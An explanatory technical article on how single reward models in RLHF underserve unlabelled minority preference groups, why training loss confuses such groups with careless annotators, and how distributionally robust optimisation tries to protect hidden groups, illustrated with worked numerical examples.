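# Finding the users a preference model serves worst when their groups are unlabelled

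## Why a preference model fails some users, and what is missing when groups are unlabelled

A preference model predicts which of two texts a person will like better. Chatbot developers rely on such models because almost anyone can pick the better of two answers, but nobody can fully specify what makes an answer good. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read pairs of responses written by a language model and choose the one they prefer in each pair. Developers then fit a reward model to those choices so that it gives preferred responses higher scores. Finally, they tune the language model to write responses that score highly.

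One reward model normally serves all users. When their preferences differ, the model fits some users better than others, and those it fits worst may form a group that nobody has labelled. Several methods try to find and protect these users without labels. Whether these methods can succeed depends on what causes the poor fit and on what information the data retain about who made each choice.

### From choices to scores

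A comparison is one annotator's choice between two responses to the same prompt. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that the probability of choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

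The model gives a response a 50% probability of being chosen when the two scores are equal, 73% when its score is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. The Bradley–Terry loss of a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

Suppose a prompt asks how to poach an egg, response A is two lines long, response B fills a page, and the model scores A one point higher. An annotator who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks B adds 1.31. The choice of B is a high-loss example, meaning the current model gives the recorded label a low probability.

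### What pooling does to a minority

Now suppose the annotators come from two preference groups. A preference group is a set of people whose choices follow a shared pattern that differs from other people's, and it need not match any demographic category. Say 80% of annotators like short replies and pick A 90% of the time, while the other 20% like long ones and pick A 10% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. The model minimizes its loss by predicting that 74%, which means scoring A about 1.05 points above B. A model fitted only to the majority would score A 2.2 points above B, and one fitted only to the minority would score B 2.2 points above A. The pooled model therefore understates the majority's preference for A and ranks the two replies in the wrong order for the minority.

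Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove the general case in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Minimising the pooled loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model's predictions and the weighted sum Σ η(u) p_u, where η(u) is group u's share of the data and p_u are its choice probabilities. The best single model therefore reproduces this weighted sum, and a group's influence on it is proportional to the group's share.

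They also show that, for reward models that are linear in some features, the distance between the pooled parameters and the parameters that would suit group u is at least ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D. Here η(u) is the group's share, D limits the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups of 80% and 20%, this lower bound is four times as high for the small group. The bound doesn't estimate the actual distance, but when Chakraborty and colleagues trained single reward models on simulated users, accuracy for the minority group did fall as its share fell.

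The averaging is exact for a single pair, but it differs slightly over many responses because each response's one score has to account for all the comparisons it appears in. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that with unlimited data and a free score for every response, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to one response's score to zero gives the condition that the model's average win rate for that response equals its real average win rate in the population.

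Win rates count choices but don't measure how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer applicants lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

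Reward models in practice may treat minorities worse than the averaging result suggests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two datasets with several judgements of each pair of responses: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four judgements each, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five judgements each. When annotators were split, their Bradley–Terry models still favoured one response about as firmly as when annotators agreed, even after training on every individual label. Averaging alone would have given the two responses in a split pair nearly equal scores. One plausible reason for the difference is that a reward model scores all prompts with the same parameters, so if it learns to score short responses higher on uncontroversial prompts, it also does so on prompts where people disagree about brevity.

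### Three levels of missing information

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is not given to the model, and the annotator's identity is one of their main cases. Datasets differ in how much information about that identity they keep.

Some preference datasets record in detail who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, and links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile covering age, gender, religion, country and more. With group labels like these, a developer can measure worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and can use the groups in training. *PAFO* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which a reward model is first trained on everybody's comparisons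 and leans towards the majority, and a copy is then trained further on the minority's comparisons alone.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a single model to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, by giving a group more weight as its losses accumulate. Gemma-2B, a small language model, was trained this way on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than when trained without the group weights.

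But labels help only if they match how preferences differ. People who like long replies may be spread evenly across every age band and country in the data, so sorting by age or country would not group them together. Asking people what they value may not fix this. In PRISM, the values participants stated in a survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing one response over another. Kirk and colleagues suggest that confounders in the conversations, the models or the task design may explain this.

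Other datasets have no group labels but do have annotator identifiers, so an analyst can at least see which comparisons came from the same person. Averaging each person's choices distinguishes someone who picks the long reply nine times in ten from someone who picks it half the time. A method can then sort people by such patterns or fit a model to each cluster.

How well this works depends on how many answers each person gave, and that number is often small. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a release of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, with 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about two and a half per user. Its filter kept only users with at least five comparisons, and only the prompts and pairs most likely to show personal taste. After this filter, the median user had 7 comparisons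 in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM.

A person's preference is much easier to distinguish from chance with 22 comparisons than with 7. Suppose every comparison sets a long reply against a short one. Someone who clicks at random has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the long reply at least 6 times out of 7, and would then appear to prefer long replies. The chance of picking it at least 19 times out of 22 is about 1 in 2,300. Real users' preferences are harder to infer because they write their own prompts and no two of their comparisons test quite the same preference.

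Some datasets have neither group labels nor user identifiers, only a prompt, two responses and a choice. *PEARL* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena this way, as a collection of anonymous votes with no persistent user IDs, though presumably it is referring to a different release from the one with identifiers. Without identifiers, a method cannot average over a user's examples. It can give more weight to high-loss examples, or it can treat each comparison as a draw from one of several hidden groups. *MiCRo* (2025) takes the second approach, using a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt. It groups comparisons rather than people, so two choices by the same user may land in different groups without the data showing it. According to the results that Halpern and colleagues survey, one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population where everybody is indifferent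 from one that splits evenly into opposed camps, but two per annotator can, under mild conditions.

Unlabelled groups are groups that exist in the data without any record of who belongs to them, whether or not identifiers survive. Many datasets lose still more information before training. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several annotators into one label. Merging hurts a minority more than averaging does. In the egg example, individual annotators choose the long reply 26% of the time, but it wins only about 11% of majority votes among five randomly drawn annotators. A reward model fitted to those votes would give the short reply a lead of 2.0 points, nearly the 2.2 it would have in a model fitted to the majority alone. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) took a related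 step, keeping only the three most similar annotations for each task so that outliers would not interfere. When three of five annotators agree, this removes the other two, whether they have a settled preference of their own or were not reading.

### Two errors, and the kinds of careless answering

A method that works without labels can miss a real minority. The people in it then keep a model that suits somebody else or, if the method cleans the data, lose even the small influence they had. The method can also mistake noise for a minority and protect a false group, which is a cluster of users or a set of high-loss comparisons that consists mainly of careless answers. Protecting a false group pulls the model away from what other people want and benefits nobody, because careless answers don't reflect a real preference. A method that reacts to weaker signs of disagreement will tend to miss fewer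 real minorities but protect more false groups.

What counts as noise needs some care, because bad answers come in several kinds and leave different traces.

- Random clicking has no connection to the responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) expresses this with a parameter β for the annotator's ability, so that the probability of a choice becomes σ(β × score difference). At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss. Random clickers agree with nobody, including each other.
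- Fixed answering means giving the same reply whatever the question, for example always choosing the response on the left. People who do this agree with one another perfectly. If the display order never changes they can look more like a coherent group than any real minority does, and if the order is shuffled and the dataset does not store it, they look random.
- Honest mistakes come from people who do have a preference and record the wrong one, through a misclick or a misread instruction. They are scattered across everybody's answers and barely move any one person's average.

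Here, a careless annotator is someone whose answers do not express a preference, whether they are random or fixed. This excludes annotators who make honest mistakes. How often annotators make mistakes depends on the responses they compare as well as on the annotators themselves. In the same β model, annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly when β² times the variance of response quality is 1, and about 84% when it is 10. A careful annotator who sees only near-identical responses can therefore be as inaccurate as a sloppy one.

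Genuine disagreement seems common enough that discarding it along with the noise would lose useful information about preferences. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples they read by hand, response length was the most common cause (38% and 44% of cases), ahead of formatting and ambiguous prompts. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotator error.

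That conclusion is probably broadly right, but it depends on researchers inferring motives from text. A researcher looking for a reason why someone might prefer the longer reply will usually find one, even if that person clicked at random, so the method probably undercounts carelessness. Disagreements also don't have to come from stable groups, since two people who read a vague prompt differently may agree on the next one.

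### Why high loss cannot tell them apart

In the egg example, the pooled model gives the short reply a 74% chance of being chosen. When someone picks the long reply, the loss on that comparison is 1.35, whether that person belongs to the minority, clicks at random, or belongs to the majority and clicked the wrong reply by mistake. The loss depends on the prompt, the responses and the label, which are identical in all three cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same point more generally. In their model, diverse tastes and noisy decisions are both hidden variables, and training averages over them, leaving only the resulting choice probability.

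This matters because the remedies are opposite. In image recognition, unusual examples can be given more weight, while mislabelled ones can be given less or removed. For *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built versions of two standard image collections in which 20% of the pictures were atypical and another 20% had shuffled labels. In ordinary training the network gave both kinds the same range of low probabilities, and by the end ranking could not separate them. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) reports that the reverse rule, treating a small loss as the sign of a clean label, works badly for rare classes, because networks learn the common classes first and tend to mistake correctly labelled rare examples for common ones.

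D'souza and colleagues found a way to separate atypical images from mislabelled ones. Starting with the fourth pass through the data, they added flipped and cropped copies of the 20% of images the network was least sure of. The atypical images then became easier for the network, while the mislabelled ones stayed hard.

This trick probably does not carry over to preferences. An unusual picture of a horse is still correctly labelled "horse", and a network can learn to recognise it from more pictures like it. But a minority of users may choose differently from the majority on the same pair, and a model that cannot see who is choosing cannot predict both choices, however much data it has. A test of learnability therefore cannot distinguish such a minority from noise. The trick is more likely to work where the minority also writes different prompts, because the model can then use the prompts to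 predict their choices.

High loss is only a proxy for being badly served. The worst-served users are those who would gain most from a model fitted to their own preferences. A user who loves long replies and a user who clicks at random can both have high loss, but only the first would gain much from a personal model, because no model can predict random clicks. Telling the two apart takes further information, such as repeated answers from the same person or a stated reason for the choice. Xu and colleagues note that reasons help put a disagreement in context, but that reliably separating genuine variation from annotation error remains an open problem.

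## A worked example: one minority group and some careless annotators

How much high loss misleads us depends on how many annotators are careless and how often the groups disagree. A small made-up dataset illustrates this, with numbers round enough to check by hand.

One hundred annotators each compare the same 100 pairs of responses, which gives 10,000 comparisons. In every pair, A is the response the majority prefers and B is the other one.

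- Eighty annotators belong to the majority and choose A with probability 0.9.
- Ten belong to a minority. On divisive items, meaning items on which the groups hold different opinions, they choose B with probability 0.9. On all other items they answer like the majority.
- Ten are careless and click at random.

The pooled model is given the item but not the annotator, and it has enough data to predict how often A wins on each kind of item. All counts below are expected values.

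The 10% share of careless annotators is a guess. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones, and two of the three models they tracked moved five places on the leaderboard. They add that nobody has studied how ordinary visitors vote, so the real share is unknown.

### When every item is divisive

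Suppose first that the groups disagree about all 100 items. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 78% of the time. The loss is −ln 0.78 = 0.2485 when an annotator chooses A and −ln 0.22 = 1.5141 when they choose B. A minority member's mean loss is 0.1 × 0.2485 + 0.9 × 1.5141 = 1.39. The same calculation gives 0.88 for a careless annotator and 0.38 for a majority member.

In this case, loss ranks the groups correctly, but it is less informative about single comparisons. The data contain 2,200 B labels, all with the same high loss: 900 from the minority (41%), 800 from the majority (36%) and 500 from the careless annotators (23%). A method that retrains on the model's errors would use a set in which the minority is the largest group but still supplies less than half of the labels.

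### When a fifth of the items are divisive

People who disagree about some things usually agree about most others, so suppose the minority disagrees with the majority on only 20 of the 100 items. On the other 80, A wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time.

A minority member now has a mean loss of 0.54, because the pooled model predicts four fifths of their answers well. A careless annotator's mean loss rises to 1.02, because the model is more confident on the uncontroversial items and random clicks contradict it half the time. Loss now ranks the careless well above the minority. The B labels have changed hands too:

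| Who chose B | On the 20 divisive items | On the other 80 items | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 160 | 640 | 800 | 51% |
| Minority | 180 | 80 | 260 | 17% |
| Careless | 100 | 400 | 500 | 32% |
| All | 440 | 1,120 | 1,560 | 100% |

Ranking these labels by loss makes the problem worse. A B label has a loss of 1.51 on a divisive item but 1.97 on an uncontroversial one, where the model gave A a higher probability. The 1,120 comparisons with the highest loss therefore all come from items on which the two groups agree. Minority members supplied 80 of these, but only in the one in ten cases where they depart from a choice they share with everyone else. A method that took the highest-loss examples first would go through 11% of the dataset before reaching any comparison that expresses the minority's taste.

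With these group sizes, mean loss puts the minority above the careless only if more than about 59% of items are divisive.

### Excess prediction loss

An obvious fix is to subtract the loss that no model could avoid. The best model of a random clicker always predicts 50% and still has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. The best model of somebody who chooses their favourite 90% of the time has a loss of 0.33. A user's excess prediction loss is their loss under the pooled model minus their loss under the best model of that user.

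*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) calls this quantity regret and gives a small example of why it helps. One group's values are always 0.1, and the other group's values are coin tosses, either 0 or 1. We must choose a single guess for both groups, either 0.3 or 0.6. The guess of 0.6 has the lower worst-case squared error (0.26 against 0.29), but only because it fits the coin tosses slightly better, and it is far from 0.1. Comparing regrets selects 0.3. Standard worst-group training leaves out the subtraction, as *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) points out.

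*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) trained language models to do well on whichever topics had the highest loss. Using raw loss made the models concentrate almost entirely on topics that are hard to predict, such as long news stories, even where little improvement was possible. Comparing the loss on each topic with that of the topic's own baseline model corrected this.

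Subtracting each annotator's own best loss helps in the constructed dataset, but not enough. When every item is divisive, the excess loss is 1.06 for the minority and 0.19 for the careless annotators, a much wider gap than in raw loss. When a fifth of the items are divisive, it is 0.22 for the minority and 0.33 for the careless annotators, so the careless annotators still appear worse served. Most of their excess loss comes from the uncontroversial items, where the model gives A an 86% chance but they choose it half the time. The subtraction removes the loss caused by the unpredictability of their clicks, but not the loss caused by the pooled model's misplaced confidence about them. A method that minimised the largest excess loss would therefore adjust the model to suit the careless annotators.

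Excess loss ranks the minority first once more than about 29% of items are divisive, a real improvement on the 59% threshold. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of diverging preferences below 29% in one of their two datasets and above it in the other. This comparison is rough, because a pair on which a few annotators split is not quite the same as a divisive item here.

Excess loss is also harder to compute than raw loss, because it requires estimating each group's own best model. Oren and colleagues could do this because they had already sorted their sentences into topics by the words in them. Anonymous comparisons can't be sorted into groups by their words, because two people with opposite tastes may have judged the same pair of texts.

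### Lost utility

Excess loss measures how badly a model predicts a user's preferences, while lost utility measures how badly it serves that user. Lost utility is how much more the user would value the response their own model would pick than the one the pooled model picks.

In the constructed dataset, the pooled model ranks A above B on every item, so a system that returns the top-ranked response always returns A, and the majority loses nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing B 90% of the time corresponds to a score gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 points, so a minority member loses 2.2 points on every divisive item, or an average of 0.44 points per item when a fifth of the items are divisive. Random clicking corresponds to a gap of zero, so careless annotators lose nothing, no matter how inaccurately the model predicts their choices.

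| Measure | Divisive items | Majority | Minority | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | All | 0.38 | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| Excess prediction loss | All | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.19 |
| Lost utility | All | 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Mean loss | One fifth | 0.34 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Excess prediction loss | One fifth | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Lost utility | One fifth | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |

Lost utility is the only one of the three measures that ranks the minority first in both cases, and it matches the definition of worst-served users. But it is easy to calculate here only because the example specifies who everyone is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which judges alignment methods by the average utility they give users, notes that under the Bradley–Terry model, many repeated comparisons by one person would reveal that person's utilities. Where users are unlabelled and may give only one comparison each, it says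 there is no hope of sorting them into clusters and estimating what each cluster wants.

The table's last column, including its 2.20, depends on two assumptions. The first is that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences, so someone who cares a great deal but reads in a hurry will seem to care only mildly. The second is that careless annotators have no preference because their clicks show a gap of zero. They may have strong tastes when they use a chatbot themselves, but the data don't show them.

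### How many answers it takes to recognise a random clicker

If the dataset has annotator identifiers, an analyst can combine all of one person's answers. There are as many minority members as clickers, so the odds that the person is a minority member rather than a clicker start at 1 to 1. On a divisive item, a minority member chooses B with probability 0.9 and a clicker with probability 0.5, so each B multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each A multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

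For a real minority member, the log odds grow on average by 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368 per comparison. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of ln 20 = 3.0, so reaching them takes about eight comparisons.

Eight comparisons is an average, and luck matters a lot with so few. Eight Bs give odds of 110 to 1, but seven Bs and one A give only 12 to 1, which is short of the 20-to-1 mark. A minority member has just a 43% chance of choosing B all eight times. With nine comparisons, eight Bs and one A give odds of 22 to 1, so 77% of minority members pass the mark.

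Uncontroversial items distinguish minority members from clickers as well as divisive items do, because a minority member chooses A on them 90% of the time and a clicker chooses it half the time. But they don't help distinguish the minority from the majority. Only divisive items do that. On those items, each B multiplies the odds that an annotator belongs to the minority rather than the majority by nine, and each A divides them by nine. Since the majority starts out eight times as large, reaching 20 to 1 in favour of the minority takes about three divisive items, or about fifteen items drawn at random if a fifth are divisive.

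A cruder test can mistake minority members for spammers. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) suggests several ways to detect spammers, including checking whether a worker's choices correlate with the pooled ratings. It treats no correlation or a negative one as a warning sign. This would work when a fifth of the items are divisive, since a minority member picks the pooled favourite 74% of the time and a clicker 50%. When every item is divisive, the minority member picks it 10% of the time and looks like the worst spammer in the dataset.

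All these counts assume that the analyst already knows the answer probabilities and which items are divisive. They also assume that each person is either careful or careless, which is probably the least realistic part of the example. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM where one annotator had scored nearly identical prompts and responses twice. In 136 of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. They argue that such inconsistency is routine for a typical annotator and not limited to a few bad ones.

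Minority members take much longer to recognise if they sometimes click at random. One who does so half the time chooses B on 70% of divisive items, and it takes about 36 comparisons to distinguish that person from someone who always clicks at random, at odds of 20 to 1. If three quarters of the clicks are random, B's share falls to 60% and about 149 comparisons are needed. Both counts exceed the number of comparisons the median user gave in PRISM or the filtered Chatbot Arena data.

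Real tastes seem to lie nearer the slow end. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated how much each of 1,396 PRISM participants rewards length when rating several responses to the same prompt. On a standardised scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would reward shorter responses, other things being equal, which is close to the minority's share of the constructed dataset. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to identify who these people were. Across the features Chen and colleagues measured, estimates from the two halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. In their simulations, correlations were almost as low even when people really did differ.

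### A careless habit that looks like a taste

Random clicking can at least be detected with enough answers. Suppose the ten clickers are instead people who never read the responses and try to pick the longer one, but misclick one time in ten. On divisive items, A is short and B is long, as in the egg example, so these annotators choose B 90% of the time. Suppose the minority really does like long replies.

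When every item is divisive, A now wins 74% of the time, as in the egg example, where a fifth of the annotators preferred long replies. The choices have the same distribution in both cases. Minority members and length-pickers have the same mean loss (1.24) and excess loss (0.92). Each choice of B multiplies the odds that an annotator is one rather than the other by 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many comparisons there are. The minority still loses 2.2 points of utility per item and the length-pickers lose none, but no calculation from their choices can show this difference.

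Adding uncontroversial items helps distinguish careless annotators who always pick the longer response from people who like length only on certain prompts. When the worse response is longer, the careless annotators choose it and the others don't. The items don't help with people who prefer longer replies everywhere, because they would give the same answers as the careless annotators.

Common screens for careless work also miss annotators who always pick the longer response. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) defines a spammer as someone whose answers do not depend on an item's true label. These annotators don't fit that definition wherever longer responses tend to be better. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) uses a model called MACE, which gives each annotator a probability of answering correctly and a personal pattern of labels for when they are not trying. That pattern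 can describe always clicking on the left, but not a rule that depends on the texts. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating items, rewording them and changing their order. These tests catch random clickers, but the longer response usually remains the longer one after all three changes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks also miss annotators who misread a criterion the same way every time.

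Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The length-picker might want long replies and choose them sensibly, want nothing and follow a fixed rule, or want short replies and reliably choose the opposite. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which is true, because the fixed rule with no wants is among the simplest. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people that cannot come from observation alone.

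In practice nobody takes the third explanation seriously, so the choice is between the first two. Experiments that change the length help less with that choice than one might expect. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was almost always the longer one. The researchers then generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the best ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The best documents' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Length clearly mattered, but Yang and colleagues say the result does not separate length bias from substance, since a longer document may contain more useful analysis. The same doubt applies to *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), where the clinical answers people preferred were systematically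 longer but no better on safety. Those people may have mistaken length for quality, or they may have wanted a fuller explanation.

Evidence about how someone reached a choice is more useful here. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) pairs each preference label with estimates of which words the annotator looked at. Choosing a long reply without looking at most of it would suggest a shortcut. Written comments help too. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. The pattern held even when they counted only requests from earlier conversations. Someone who picks the longer response to save effort has little reason to write such requests, so the requests probably reflect a real taste. However, the search rules found requests for longer answers from only 24% of participants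 and for shorter ones from 7%, and a hand check suggested that the rules missed about four requests in five.

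## Autocomplete for two dialects: optimising for the worst case without knowing the groups

When a dataset doesn't record who made each choice, loss is often the only guide to who is badly served, though a poor one. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) presents a training method based on loss. It is meant for products such as speech recognisers, which work well on average but badly for people with minority accents, and whose developers rarely know which users have which accent. The method minimises the loss on the worst-off part of the data instead of the average loss. It needs only a loss for each example, so developers can apply it to preference comparisons as easily as to speech.

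### Protecting every group that could be hiding in the data

Suppose the data are a mixture of K groups:

P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_K P_K

Here P_k is the distribution of group k's examples and α_k is the group's share of the data. The group's risk, R_k, is the model's average loss on those examples. The aim is to make the largest of these risks as small as possible. But without group labels the developer can't compute R_k, because they don't know the shares, the distributions or even how many groups there are.

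Hashimoto and colleagues get round this by protecting every group of a certain size that could be hiding in the data. Give each example a weight L, which can't be negative, and let the weights average 1. Each choice of weights turns P into a different distribution Q. The chi-squared divergence measures how far Q is from P, and it equals the average of (L − 1)² over the data. The robust risk at radius r is the highest average loss that any weighting within that distance can produce:

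R_dro(r) = max of avg(L × loss), where avg(L) = 1 and avg((L − 1)²) ≤ r

Choosing the model with the lowest robust risk is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means training against the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit.

Each hidden group corresponds to one of these weightings. If a group makes up a tenth of the data and its examples don't overlap with anyone else's, giving them a weight of 10 and everyone else's a weight of 0 turns P into P_k. If the examples do overlap, the weights are less extreme, and they never exceed 1/α_k. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that (L − 1)² is at most (1/α_k − 1)², so P_k lies within that radius. The robust risk is the highest risk of any distribution within the radius, so it can't be lower than R_k. A developer who guesses a lower limit α for the smallest group's share can therefore limit every group's risk without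 finding the groups.

For a minority group, the radius in this proof is larger than it needs to be. When α = 0.1, the printed radius is (10 − 1)² = 81, which is the value of (L − 1)² for the group's own members. The other nine tenths of the examples have a weight of 0, so their value is 1, and the average over all examples is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. In general, avg(L²) is at most 1/α, because no weight exceeds 1/α and the weights average 1. Subtracting 1 gives a radius of 1/α − 1, which is enough for a group of any size and is smaller than the printed radius whenever α is below one half. For a majority group, the printed radius is too small (0.06 for a share of 80%, when up to 0.25 may be needed). This does no harm in practice, because the developer sets the radius by the smallest group.

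### Ignoring the low losses and squaring the high ones

Searching over all possible weightings sounds hard, but the problem reduces to choosing a single number, a threshold η. For any η, and any weighting within the radius,

avg(L × loss) = avg(L × (loss − η)) + η ≤ avg(L × (loss − η)₊) + η ≤ √avg(L²) × √avg((loss − η)₊²) + η

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The notation (x)₊ means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so the next step only removes negative terms. The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since avg(L²) is at most 1 + r, the robust risk is at most C × √avg((loss − η)₊²) + η, with C = √(1 + r). *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) proves that the best choice of η makes this bound an equality. This version of the problem is called the dual form.

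An example whose loss is below the threshold η has no influence on training. Above η, the excess loss is squared, so an example's influence on the model grows in proportion to its excess. With η = 1, a comparison with a loss of 0.9 has no influence, and one with a loss of 2.0 has twice the influence of one with a loss of 1.5. To train a model, Hashimoto and colleagues fix η, minimise the average squared excess by ordinary gradient descent, and then search for the best η.

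The constant they give for this formula doesn't match their definition of the divergence. They give C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1), which is 12.8 for α = 0.1, but a radius of 81 should give √82 = 9.1. The extra 2 appears to come from Duchi and Namkoong, who put a factor of one half in front of the divergence. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) also uses the halved divergence, but it halves the radius too, so its constant is 9.1.

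| Radius used | Value for α = 0.1 | Constant C | Smallest share it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/α − 1 | 9 | 3.2 | 10% |
| (1/α − 1)², as in the proof | 81 | 9.1 | 1.2% |
| 2(1/α − 1)², implied by the printed constant | 162 | 12.8 | 0.6% |

All three radii give valid upper limits on the risk of a group with a 10% share. But a developer who enters 0.1 into the printed formula is guarding against any subset as small as 0.6% of the data, or about 61 comparisons in 10,000. A subset that small is more likely to consist of mistakes. The error in the formula matters less if the developer tunes η directly, which Hashimoto and colleagues suggest is possible, because C is not used to fit the model once η is fixed.

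A simpler relative, conditional value at risk (CVaR), has no such constant to get wrong. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) defines it by capping each example's weight at 1/α. The worst weighting under this cap puts 1/α on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses and zero on the rest, so CVaR is the average loss over that fraction. Its dual form is avg((loss − η)₊)/α + η, with no squaring. Since a group with share α never needs a weight above 1/α, CVaR is also an upper bound on the group's risk, and it is never higher than the chi-squared risk at the radii in the table. Hashimoto and colleagues preferred the chi-squared version because it did better than the other divergences in their experiments.

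Both versions can find a fair compromise between hidden groups in simple cases. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, 90% of the data lie around −1 and 10% around 1, and the task is to pick one number close to the data. Minimising the average absolute distance gives about −1, the majority's value. The robust method gives a number close to 0, which is equally far from both groups. Duchi and Namkoong prove something similar for estimating means with any number of hidden groups. As α shrinks towards zero, the CVaR estimate approaches the point that minimises the worst group's error, without using group labels. In their example, every group's data are equally spread around the group's own centre, so one group's loss is higher than another's only if its centre is farther from the estimate. Random clickers in a preference dataset break this condition because the randomness of their choices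 raises their loss.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues also wanted to know what happens after a model is released. People who get poor results tend to stop using it, and those who have left add nothing to the data for the next model, which then serves the remaining members of their group even worse. They call this disparity amplification. In their model of it, a group with λ_k users in one round has, in the next round,

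λ_k × ν(R_k) + b_k

users, where ν(R_k) is the fraction who stay, which falls as the group's risk rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

In the simplest example, every user in one group has the value −1 and every user in a second group has the value 1. The model is a single number, its loss is the squared distance to the user's value, and a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays. If the groups are equal in size, the average loss is lowest at 0, where both groups have a loss of 1 and 37% of each stays. If the second group reaches 60% of the users, the average loss is lowest at 0.2. The larger group's loss falls to 0.64 and the smaller group's rises to 1.44, so in the next round 53% of the larger group stays but only 24% of the smaller one.

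Equal group sizes are an unstable equilibrium. If both groups gain the same number of newcomers, a small lead grows by a factor of 3/e ≈ 1.10 in each round. At the only other equilibria, the model matches one group's value completely. Using absolute distance instead of squared distance makes the instability worse, because the best estimate jumps to the larger group's value as soon as that group is ahead by a single user.

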